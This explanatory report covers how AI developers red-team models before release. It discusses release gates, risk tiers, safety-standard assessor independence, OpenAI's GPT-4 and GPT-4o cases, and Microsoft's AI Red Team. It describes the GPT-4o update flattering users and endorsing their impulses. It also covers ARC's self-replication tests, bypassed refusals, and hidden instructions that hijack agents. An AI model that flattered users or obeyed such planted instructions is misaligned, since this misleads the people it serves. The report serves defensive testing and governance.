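# Expert red-teaming before AI model releases: how risk tiers decide who tests and how often

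## Expert red-teaming, release gates and risk tiers

Expert red-teaming is open-ended, manual adversarial testing of an AI model by specialists in the harm in question. A virologist, for example, tries to get the model to give dangerous biological advice, while a clinician looks for medical advice that would hurt a patient. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use expert red-teaming before major releases, alongside cheaper tests that software can run and score.

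Expert red-teaming of AI models is a recent practice. OpenAI had outside experts test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). Its competitor Anthropic began red-teaming research in the middle of that year and found a large literature on attacking ordinary software but few standards for language models, according to *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024). Two years later, Anthropic still saw no common standard. Developers used different techniques for the same threat, or the same technique in different ways, which made it hard to compare the safety of their models.

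Specialists are scarce, testing by hand is slow, and an outside team may have only a few days with a model. Organisations therefore ration expert testing, mostly through release gates and risk tiers. A release gate is a checkpoint that a model may not pass until testers have finished specified tests and someone has approved the results. A risk tier is a level assigned to a model or product based on its capabilities or use, and it determines which tests and protections are required. For the most capable models, the tier often depends on a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability that moves a model into a higher tier.

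### What an expert notices and a fixed test misses

Suppose a clinician plays a patient with backache who asks whether ibuprofen is safe. The model correctly answers that most adults can take it for a few days at the dose on the packet. The patient next mentions that he takes tablets for high blood pressure, and then that he has had the backache for two months and takes ibuprofen every day. The model keeps reassuring him. A layperson would see nothing wrong with its last answer, but the clinician knows that regular ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, and that the model should have changed its advice when the patient mentioned the blood pressure tablets.

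An automated evaluation is a fixed or machine-generated set of tests that software scores and a developer can easily rerun on each version. This model would pass an automated evaluation that contained only the opening question. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) notes that most medical tests for language models use single questions with single answers.

*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) measured how much later turns matter by giving five language models the patients' questions from 238 online conversations in which patients had asked physicians follow-up questions. Another model graded the answers against the physicians' replies. The rate of wrong answers roughly tripled between the first turn and the third. GPT-5 had the best opening score, 75.2 out of 100, and lost 16.2 points by the third turn; Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and lost 25. One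 wrong answer also made a later wrong answer 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the figures are dated. Still, a test of opening questions alone would have ranked GPT-5 and Claude Haiku highest and missed that they had the steepest declines.

*ThReadMed-QA* is itself an automated evaluation, which complicates the contrast between expert and automated testing. Once someone knows that follow-up questions cause a model to make mistakes, software can ask them too. Experts contribute by noticing the fault in the first place and knowing what a good answer would have contained. Scoring depends heavily on that knowledge. In *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a test built from long medical conversations, language models used as graders agreed with human reviewers only about 40% of the time when they had no set points to check. They agreed 85 to 92% of the time when given such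 points, which take medical knowledge to write.

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes several drawbacks of testing by hand. Red-teamers change their prompts in response to a model's answers and focus on apparent weaknesses, so the results of two exercises are seldom comparable, unlike scores from a fixed set of prompts given to every model. Inexperienced reviewers also miss or misjudge harmful output. OpenAI expects misjudgement to become a bigger problem as models become more capable, because testers will need more knowledge to assess the answers.

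Neither method directly measures whether a model makes a person more capable. For that, researchers run an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

### From a finding to a repeatable test

Expert red-teaming usually runs in a cycle, and the Anthropic account describes the early steps. Specialists first write down who might be harmed, who might cause the harm, and what the model would contribute to the threat. They then probe the model by hand, at first without much structure. As they learn where it fails, they settle on inputs that reliably trigger the failure. In the ibuprofen case, the clinician might find that the model goes wrong whenever a patient mentions an existing prescription after the first answer.

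The developer then tries to fix the fault by training the model further or by changing safeguards such as trained refusals, content filters, monitoring and account bans. The experts test again, because the fix may have failed or created a new fault, such as making the model refuse to discuss painkillers at all.

The finding then becomes part of regression testing, in which developers rerun earlier tests, including those for failures that people first found by hand, to check that a new version has not brought back a fault. Anthropic has a language model write hundreds or thousands of variations on an expert's input, which covers far more cases in much less time. OpenAI first sorts its findings by whether each example breaks an existing policy or shows the need for a new one, then reuses the sound data in automated evaluations of later models. The cycle ends when someone decides whether the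 model may proceed.

An older medical exercise shows why the reruns matter. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts for OpenAI models of the time. Reviewers with medical training judged 25.8% of GPT-3.5's responses and 16% of GPT-4's inappropriate. But 21.5% of the responses that were appropriate from GPT-3.5 became inappropriate in updated models, a regression that an average score would have hidden.

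Regression tests look only for faults that somebody has already found, but a new version of a model may have new abilities and fail in new ways. OpenAI lists this among the weaknesses of red-teaming in general, because the findings reflect a model at one moment in its development. A developer that replaces hand-testing with more and more old tests will get better at catching known faults, but not new ones.

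### Which version, and at which gate

A model keeps changing while people test it, so the checkpoint they test (a state of the model saved during training) may differ from the launch candidate, the version the developer intends to release. Testers may also receive a helpful-only model, a variant without trained refusals, to measure what the model can do when it does not refuse.

The version of the model that experts test limits what they can find. OpenAI points out that an early model without protections helps experts assess new capabilities but cannot reveal gaps in protections added later. If a protected launch candidate refuses every dangerous request, the testers learn something about its refusals but little about what a user could get by bypassing them. A developer therefore needs to test both versions of a model with serious capabilities, which doubles the demand on the same few experts.

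A model's life has three natural places for a gate:

- Before internal use, when the developer's own staff start working with the model and may connect it to the company's code and computers.
- Before limited release, when selected customers or partners get access.
- Before public release, when anyone can try it, including people with time and reason to attack it. Developers often publish a system card at this point, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

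When the first gate should come depends on the harm. A model that gives bad medical advice becomes dangerous when patients start to rely on it, so a gate before limited release may be early enough. A model that can break into computer systems could do damage from inside the developer's own network, so testing it only before public release would be too late.

A release gate also requires someone with the power to stop the release. Ofcom advises firms to keep the option of ending a model's roll-out if they find too many vulnerabilities. If nobody has that power, or nobody has said what result would trigger its use, the tests can inform the launch but not prevent it.

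### Three kinds of tester

The development team knows the system best. They know what went into training and which safeguards are planned, and they can test any checkpoint at any time and fix the problems they find. But they also have a deadline and a stake in a good result, and they may know nothing about viruses or medicine.

An internal red team is a group inside the company, separate from the people who built the product. Because it attacks one system after another, it develops skills that a product team has little chance to acquire. The company can give it nearly the same access to the system as the developers have. Its independence depends on who sets its budget and who hears its objections.

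An outside body can bring knowledge that a company cannot easily hire. Anthropic notes that government agencies hold much of the expertise on national-security risks, and it has gone to specialist organisations for other subjects, such as Thorn for child safety. An outside body is also the most independent of the developer's plans. Its weak point is access, since the developer normally decides which version of the model it sees, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on. At OpenAI, internal teams set the first testing priorities based on what they know of the model's capabilities, and outside experts later refine or widen them. This saves the experts time, but it also lets the company influence where they start looking.

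An outside evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, with or without testing the model. Under EU product law, organisations called notified bodies are designated to certify products before sale. Safety engineers have long made a similar distinction between testing and auditing. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains that an assessment judges whether a system is safe enough, while an audit examines whether people followed the procedures and whether the procedures work, so a system can pass an audit without having been judged safe.

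### Matching the assessor to the hazard

The idea that greater danger calls for a more independent assessor is much older than language models. Its best-known version is in IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electronic systems on which safety depends, such as an automatic shutdown in a chemical plant. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 requiring the most reliability, and requires a more independent assessor at higher levels. The table follows the draft text in IEC (1997). The draft has separate tables for consequences and safety levels, which apply to different phases of a project, and the required independence rises in the same steps in both.

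| Typical consequence of failure | Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor injury | 1 | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Independent person, or independent department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Independent department, or independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation |

*Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from the industrial control systems maker Yokogawa, gives the same steps for the four safety levels in the 2010 edition.

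Where the table offers a choice, the draft points to the more independent assessor if the design is new or complex, the technology is new, the design features lack standardisation, or the company has no experience with anything similar. A new frontier language model would meet most of those conditions. An organisation may still use a less independent assessor than the standard highly recommends, provided it sets out its reasons.

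*A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), by the certification company Intertek, explains the rising scale as protection against self-confirmation bias, the tendency of people to find what they expect in their own work. However, an "independent organisation" need not be a different company. A note in the standard, which the equipment maker Omron still quotes in its customer guidance, lets a company use its own assessors if their unit's management and resources are separate from those of the main developers. By that reading, an internal red team that is truly separate could qualify for even the highest level.

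AI developers can borrow the principle of IEC 61508 assessment more easily than the procedure. According to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, an assessor mainly spot-checks documents and interviews staff, which takes one or two people a few days to prepare and another day or two on site. Assessors don't spend that time trying to make the system misbehave. Lundteigen also reads the 2010 edition as not permitting artificial intelligence in safety functions, partly because training data only imply what an AI system should do, whereas an engineer would want an explicit specification.

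### Who tests, and how often

A risk tier can determine who does the testing and, separately, how often they do it. Sammarco and Fries (2003) used tiers for both in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, a set of US government recommendations for mining equipment. Where a failure would cause only an injury that needs no emergency treatment, they asked for an independent person to do the assessment and recommended no schedule of repeat assessments. Where a failure could threaten life, they highly recommended a separate department or a third party, with a repeat every six months by an equally independent assessor.

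Many rules specify either who does an assessment or when it happens, but leave the other flexible. IEC 61508 specifies precisely who the assessor must be, but it allows an assessment after each phase of a project or after several, as long as one takes place before the hazard is present. IEC 61511, its offshoot for the process industries, is more specific about timing. It sets out five stages for assessment, and Lundteigen counts two as mandatory, one before start-up and another that recurs during operation, perhaps every five years. But the engineering company ABB warns readers choosing between the two standards that IEC 61511 does not tie the assessor's independence to the consequences of failure.

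Testing on a fixed schedule suits mining machinery, which may run for years with few changes, but language models change with each version, so developers mostly have to decide which versions to test. Sammarco and Fries let an assessor reuse earlier results after a change, provided somebody assesses the effect of the change and adds the new data. An AI developer that follows this approach has to decide how large a change must be before experts test the model again. The GPT-3.5 comparison suggests that an update can look like an improvement overall and still make a fifth of the previously good answers bad. If a developer requires demanding testers for its highest tier but doesn't specify what triggers a new round of testing, it can decide with each version whether to call them at all.

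## OpenAI from GPT-4 to GPT-4o: expert findings and the decision to launch

OpenAI tested and adjusted GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, with help from more than 50 outside experts. When it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025, it relied largely on its own staff. It ran automated evaluations and a trial with users, and employees did some hands-on testing. Some of them noticed before the launch that the model behaved oddly. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses.

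### Six months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. The experts came mostly from thirteen fields, including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose fields where earlier models had caused trouble or users had shown growing interest. OpenAI reported more than 50 experts but thanked 41 by name. *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, also gives the number as 41.

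Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the experts for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* and reported that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months. Most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If all 50 experts worked similar hours, the exercise took 500 to 2,000 hours in total, or roughly one to four working weeks for each field. The experts still had much longer with the model than the few days outside evaluators have had with some later models.

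OpenAI began with a guess about which areas carried the most risk, had the experts test those areas, and adjusted its priorities as results came in. It repeated this as it added safeguards, so the experts tested several checkpoints. The main early one, which OpenAI called GPT-4-early, could follow instructions but had few safeguards. It already refused some innocent requests, so it was not quite a helpful-only model. Later checkpoints had the safeguards OpenAI was developing for launch. OpenAI did not focus on the raw model, the version before any fine-tuning, because the experts had found it hard to use.

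Microsoft, which planned to build GPT-4 into its own products, started with the raw model. More than 20 of its specialists tested it, and more than 50 later tested the Bing Chat search assistant in weekly rounds. According to the Frontier Model Forum case study, the second group found new risks even though it started from a list the first group had drawn up. Testing only the raw model can therefore miss some of the faults in a product built on it.

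### What the experts found and what OpenAI changed

Experts on weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that this time saving would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. But many answers were too vague or impractical to use, longer answers were more likely to contain errors, and the experts could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances.

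Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor on the team, gave Murgia a more alarming account. He said he had used GPT-4, connected to outside sources of information, to suggest a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon. The two accounts may be compatible, since suggesting a compound is easier than engineering one that works, and the outside sources may have helped. But they would give readers quite different impressions of the danger.

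The cybersecurity results were milder. Outside specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It could draft realistic deceptive emails if the tester supplied background on the target.

OpenAI used prompts from the experts to train GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests, and their findings helped it decide which automated evaluations to build. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 at launch was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. These figures compare GPT-4 with an older model, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the experts' work. The experts' impressions are closer to a before-and-after comparison, since Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign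 Relations, and other security testers told Murgia that the model's answers became considerably safer during the test period.

Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, still found overt stereotypes in later versions. She also found more invented names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. OpenAI acknowledged that its experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected what they looked for. Only one tester, the Nairobi lawyer Boru Gollo, was African.

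OpenAI also released GPT-4 before settling whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help. It had asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, to test for this, and ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at it. However, ARC could not fine-tune the model for the task and never received the final version, which could take in more text at once and solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version with its own fine-tuning, but it launched the model without waiting for those tests.

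OpenAI also asked forecasters with good track records how launching GPT-4 might affect competition between AI developers, since a race could lead companies to lower their safety standards. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk. OpenAI went ahead in March and described the decision as a balance between limiting risk, allowing useful applications and learning from real use. It did not name a test result that would have delayed the launch.

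It is also unclear how much the people with the power to delay the launch knew. Nathan Labenz, a GPT-4 red-teamer, recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that OpenAI's board did not know users could get around the model's refusals, and had not tried GPT-4 before its early release. This is one participant's account, and he was critical of the company. Futurism's *How About a Break?* quotes Aviv Ovadya, another member of the team, as arguing that companies have little incentive to slow a release enough for proper red-teaming.

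### How OpenAI organises outside testing

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) later described the company's method in four steps, from choosing the testers to reusing their results.

OpenAI first decides which areas to test and whom to invite. For each area, it tries to write a starting question about what could go wrong, who could get hurt and who or what would cause it. The answers determine which testers it needs. OpenAI needed scientists and cybersecurity specialists for GPT-4, and people who knew about misleading pictures and bias for the image generator DALL·E 3. It also considers testers' languages, ages and locations. It is more willing to leave an area to automated evaluations if it already has good ones.

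The second step is to choose a checkpoint, and every option has a drawback. An early model without safeguards may be awkward to use, may not show everything the finished model can do, and may need special preparation by engineers. A checkpoint with trained refusals lets testers look for gaps in them, but it may still lack the public product's monitoring and account bans. Testers can examine the complete set of protections only after launch, when ordinary users already have access.

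OpenAI then writes instructions and chooses how testers will access the model. It gives them broad freedom when it wants to discover unfamiliar risks, but may specify the subject, the type of attacker and the format for results when it wants to check a known danger. Some testers use the ordinary product, some connect their own software to the model, and others use a special page that displays several answers side by side. They usually record each prompt with the model's response, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for it.

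In the final step, OpenAI turns the records into automated evaluations. For DALL·E 3, testers found gaps in the protections against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI then had GPT-4 generate many more prompts, using the testers' prompts as examples. A second GPT-4-based program checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL·E 3 refused the prohibited ones or rewrote them acceptably.

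Ahmad and colleagues admit several limits besides findings going out of date. This kind of red-teaming takes a lot of time and money, which smaller organisations may not have. Reading harmful material and thinking like an attacker can hurt the testers, especially those from groups the material targets. A record of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Early access may also give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Their main response to the time and expense is to turn each exercise into as many reusable automated evaluations as possible.

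The method covers how to produce a finding but not what OpenAI must do with it. The paper itself calls for using red-teaming alongside thresholds set by outsiders and ways of holding developers accountable for the risks testers discover. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem five months later, with a fault that its employees had partly noticed.

### The evidence before the GPT-4o update

GPT-4o went through extensive outside testing before its first release in May 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes work with more than 100 outside red-teamers, and testers found that the model sometimes imitated a user's voice without being asked. Over the next year, OpenAI released five major updates that changed the model's personality and helpfulness.

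These updates went through a lighter process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company used internal and external red-teaming for frontier models and risky new product features. It does not mention any red-teaming of the April update, which OpenAI had expected to be fairly subtle and did not announce in advance. The risk tiers under which OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical would have helped little here, since they concern severe harms such as cyberattacks.

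Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI initially explained it as the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so this probably weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

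Before launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the update. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'.

| Check | What OpenAI learned | Role in the launch decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated evaluations of ability and personality | Results looked good in general | Estimated how useful the model would be |
| Safety evaluations | OpenAI reported no failure | Could block a launch, but mostly covered malicious use and high-stakes questions |
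| Hands-on testing by employees | Some said the behaviour felt slightly off | OpenAI had no formal rule for blocking a launch on such grounds |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version | Their approval persuaded OpenAI to launch |

The hands-on testing, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", was looser than expert red-teaming. Experienced model designers talked to the model and judged whether it seemed helpful, respectful and consistent with the company's written principles. They were not necessarily trying to make it fail, and were not specialists in fields such as mental health.

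None of the automated evaluations in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had known about it for years. The 2023 GPT-4 System Card defined the term and noted that the tendency could worsen as models grew. It also advised companies building on GPT-4 to consider how changes in tone or personality might affect users. By 2025 OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. A regression test for sycophancy might have caught the fault without relying on anyone's intuition.

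The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then measured its success partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that measure. So the good results couldn't rule out the fault that the employees may have sensed, and flattery could even have caused those results.

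OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluation and A/B test results because of a few testers' subjective comments. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers' vibe checks on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

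Accounts differ on how clear the warning about sycophancy was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on tests, and some testers worried more about tone and style. In a New York Times investigation, which the Khaleej Times republished as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users in the trial preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, goes further, reporting that the team found the model too sycophantic and warned against release, and that management approved it to prioritise engagement.

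The remedy depends on which account is right. If the testers could only say that something felt wrong, OpenAI needed a way to investigate vague concerns, but if they named the fault, it already had a specific finding and chose to launch anyway. In both accounts, people testing by hand raised a concern and managers gave more weight to users' reactions.

### The withdrawal and the new rules

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The Decoder reports that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy.

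OpenAI then changed its rules to require explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination (made-up information), deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, whereas OpenAI had previously used its hallucination and deception evaluations mostly to track progress. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgements, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

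Under OpenAI's stated policy, behavioural problems can block a launch. The company did not say how many testers must object, how specific their objections must be, or who decides when testers' views conflict with quantitative results.

### How much weight a few testers should carry

There is a good case against giving every uneasy tester a veto. In the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before release, and that models often seem odd during development. Testers can easily talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad, and he thought relying on such judgements felt risky. The April warning is also easy to remember because it turned out to be right, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers have felt uneasy about a harmless update.

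A made-up example shows how quickly false alarms could add up. Ten employees try each update, and each has a 10% chance of objecting to a good model. If one objection were enough to block a launch, OpenAI would block about 65% of its good updates, but requiring three objections would reduce that to about 7%. If each employee had a 40% chance of objecting to a faulty model, requiring three objections would still block about 83% of faulty models.

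Real testers would be less independent, because they work in the same team and may talk each other into or out of a concern. Three objections would therefore be less informative than in the calculation. OpenAI did not disclose how many employees tried the April update or how many disliked it, so outsiders can't tell how strong the warning was. But the example shows why a company has to decide in advance how much weight to give an objection. Otherwise, managers can dismiss three complaints as noise if they want to launch, or stop a good update over one if they are nervous.

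After an objection, OpenAI could also delay the launch briefly before deciding whether to veto it, so that testers can find examples of the behaviour and rate their severity, as it usually asks outside red-teamers to do. In April 2025, a few days of this testing might have supported the "slightly off" objection with conversations in which the model praised bad decisions. Employees could then have checked whether the new version did this more often than the old one. If it did not, the false alarm would have delayed the launch by a few days.

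Manual findings changed GPT-4 because OpenAI had set aside months to act on them, although it launched the model before ARC could finish its work. With GPT-4o, the employees raised their concerns when the update was nearly ready and the other results were good. A manual finding will reliably affect a launch only if the release gate specifies how much weight it carries. OpenAI's new policy allows such a finding to block a launch, but managers decide each time whether it is serious enough.

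## Microsoft: which products go to the central red team

Microsoft's central AI Red Team probably doesn't test most of the company's AI products, because there are far more than it can handle. From July 2025 to June 2026, employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before, which is consistent with the 67 that the news site digit.fyi reported for 2024.

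The two counts cover different periods, and one operation can cover several products. Microsoft staff report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that the team had tested more than 100 products in just over 80 operations by October 2024. At that ratio, 100 operations would cover about 125 products, or one for every 20 that went through review.

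### Why the team stopped testing only by hand

Microsoft set up the AI Red Team in 2018. At first the team looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fooled older kinds of machine-learning software. Its work changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023. The products it has tested since then have included models that customers use through Microsoft's cloud, as well as apps, plugins and copilots (Microsoft's name for AI assistants) with a model built in.

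Bullwinkel and colleagues say fully manual testing became impractical for two reasons. Each product took more work to test, because models gained new abilities, began to handle images and sound, and turned into agents that use other software on a person's behalf. Microsoft was also building many more products. The researchers don't say how long an operation takes, so outsiders can't work out how many more people the team would have needed to keep testing everything by hand.

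### How an operation runs

The team starts with the damage a failure could do and works back to how that failure could happen. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model with rudimentary knowledge of biology may not need to be tested for whether it helps people make biological weapons. The same language model needs more attention if it summarises patient records than if it helps people write stories.

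For each attack, the testers record the system, the techniques, the weakness, the harm and the person they are imitating, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

The red team only identifies risks, and the product team has to fix them. In one operation, testers found that a video-processing app used an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal resources. The product team updated the component and cut it off from the network. The flaw was in ordinary software, so a test of the AI model alone would have missed it.

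Hand-written attacks remain useful even against advanced models. Researchers can compute attacks from a model's internal workings, but this takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple hand-written attacks often work as well, and sometimes better. When they tested a model that accepts text and pictures, for example, they found its refusals much weaker for picture inputs. A text-only safety benchmark would have overstated that model's safety.

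### What sends a product to the central team

A Microsoft employee who wants to release a generative AI product first answers a few factual questions. Software then assigns requirements to the product based on the answers. Microsoft recently revised the system's rules so that people without specialist knowledge could find the right requirements.

The product team does the baseline testing under the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook. Central teams get more involved with capable general-purpose models and other high-impact technologies. They also get involved when a product counts as a Sensitive Use, which means that its foreseeable use or misuse could do one of the following:

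- Seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might.
- Cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might.
- Restrict human rights, as cameras with image recognition in public places might restrict the right to assemble.

The Office of Responsible AI, which runs Sensitive Use reviews, handled more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, out of about 1,900 since 2019. Over 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar software. With 450 reviews a year and 100 red team operations, most reviews can't include a full operation. The AI Red Team takes on "novel, high-impact" technologies and risk scenarios, but the transparency report does not define either term.

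Three recent products show how much the division of labour varies. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, qualified for a Sensitive Use review because it can act on the user's behalf. The AI Red Team helped identify its main risks, such as hidden instructions in outside material that could hijack the agent. The product team then ran the evaluations and made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

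Copilot Health, which answers questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices, also had a Sensitive Use review. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged its clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The product team ran red-teaming exercises, but Microsoft does not mention the AI Red Team in its account. Microsoft first released the product to selected adults in the United States.

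Microsoft's developers did much of the testing of its image generator MAI-Image-1 themselves. They tested it without filters, added filters, and tested it again with their own prompts and a public benchmark. The model sometimes added children to scenes when the user had not asked for any, so they made the filters stricter, accepting that this would block some harmless pictures. People reviewed more than 2,000 images generated by the model's successor, which also went through a central evaluation before its preview on Microsoft's platform for developers.

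Microsoft leaves less to the development team's judgement with its most capable models. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft runs automated benchmarks on these models to measure general abilities such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. It runs them during and after initial training, after the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, and before deployment, and repeats them at least every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft uses deeper testing, including adversarial testing, to assess whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks or do expert work on its own. Microsoft repeats this assessment only when something materially changes the model's risks, such as further training that could affect a dangerous ability.

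The deeper assessment rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each danger. If a risk is high or critical, Microsoft must reduce it to medium or low with safeguards before deployment, or pause the model's development and deployment. The framework also covers loss of human control and harmful manipulation, but Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for either.

| Product or model | What triggers the extra scrutiny | Who tests | Who approves |
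| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary generative AI product | Answers to factual questions | Mainly the product team | "Assessment teams" review results, but the transparency report names no final approver |
| Sensitive Use | One of the three criteria | Product team, with guidance from the Office of Responsible AI and sometimes the AI Red Team | The transparency report names no final approver |
| Novel, high-impact technology | No published definition | AI Red Team, alongside the product team | The transparency report names no final approver |
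| Frontier model | Benchmark results that show frontier capabilities | Microsoft's evaluators, with qualified outsiders where appropriate | Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |

The frontier trigger depends on test results, so it is harder for a developer to dispute than a questionnaire. But Microsoft does not publish the scores that lead to a deeper assessment. The benchmarks also measure general ability, so they might miss a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at everything else. Microsoft plans to test more directly for dangerous abilities as evaluations improve.

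### How PyRIT multiplies one finding

PyRIT, the red team's open-source software, lets a tester turn one failure into many tests. Suppose the clinician in the ibuprofen example finds that a model keeps reassuring a patient after he mentions his blood pressure tablets. She would record the conversation and specify that she wants to test whether the model changes its advice when told about an existing prescription.

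A language model would then write variations on her conversation, with different painkillers, illnesses and ways of mentioning the prescription. PyRIT can translate or rephrase the messages and continue a conversation over several turns. It sends each variation to the model being tested more than once, because the model may answer well the first time and badly the second. The clinician can then estimate how often the failure occurs.

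Next, a language model scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this works well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. They do not describe a fixed rule for sending doubtful scores to a person, but in several operations they asked specialists to judge material that neither they nor a language model could assess.

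This can save a lot of expert time. If the clinician tried 200 variations ten times each, she would have 2,000 answers to check, which would take about 33 hours at a minute per answer. If the software marked 100 answers as doubtful, she could read those in less than two hours. She should also read a random sample of the rest, because the software can misjudge an answer without marking it as doubtful. In *MedMT-Bench*, for example, the automated graders often disagreed with human reviewers when the graders had no set points to check. Microsoft researchers have also found that using one model to judge another can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

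In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, a related tool for testing agents. It turns red team findings and past incidents into regression tests that can run automatically whenever developers change an agent's code.

### Which tasks stay with people

People still have to decide which risks matter most, combine weaknesses across a whole system and recognise harms that nobody has defined yet. To test whether a language model could run phone scams, the red team connected it to speech software and examined how the combined system might persuade a victim. The prototype showed that criminals could use a poorly protected model this way.

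Bullwinkel and colleagues also reserve three kinds of judgement for people. The first is specialist knowledge, because automated scoring is unreliable in medicine and weapons.

Testers need to know local politics and customs to decide what to look for, because a translated test may miss what counts as harmful in another country. The red team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models had received safety training only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. But these languages all have plenty of written material for training, so the result may not hold for languages with less.

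Emotional harm is the hardest to score, because the same answer may comfort one person and hurt another. Microsoft's testers played users who had lost someone, wanted mental health advice or talked about harming themselves. The testers are working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that include realistic situations, examples of acceptable and risky answers, and a scale of possible harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues also want testers to ask themselves whether an answer makes them uncomfortable. OpenAI employees felt similar discomfort with the GPT-4o update but had no agreed way to act on it. Microsoft's guidelines could help testers explain their discomfort in terms a product team can use.

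Software can do some of the routine work even when people make the final judgement. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts about bosses and secretaries without giving their gender. It ran each prompt 50 times to look for a pattern, since a single picture would have shown little, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

### The External Red Team Alliance

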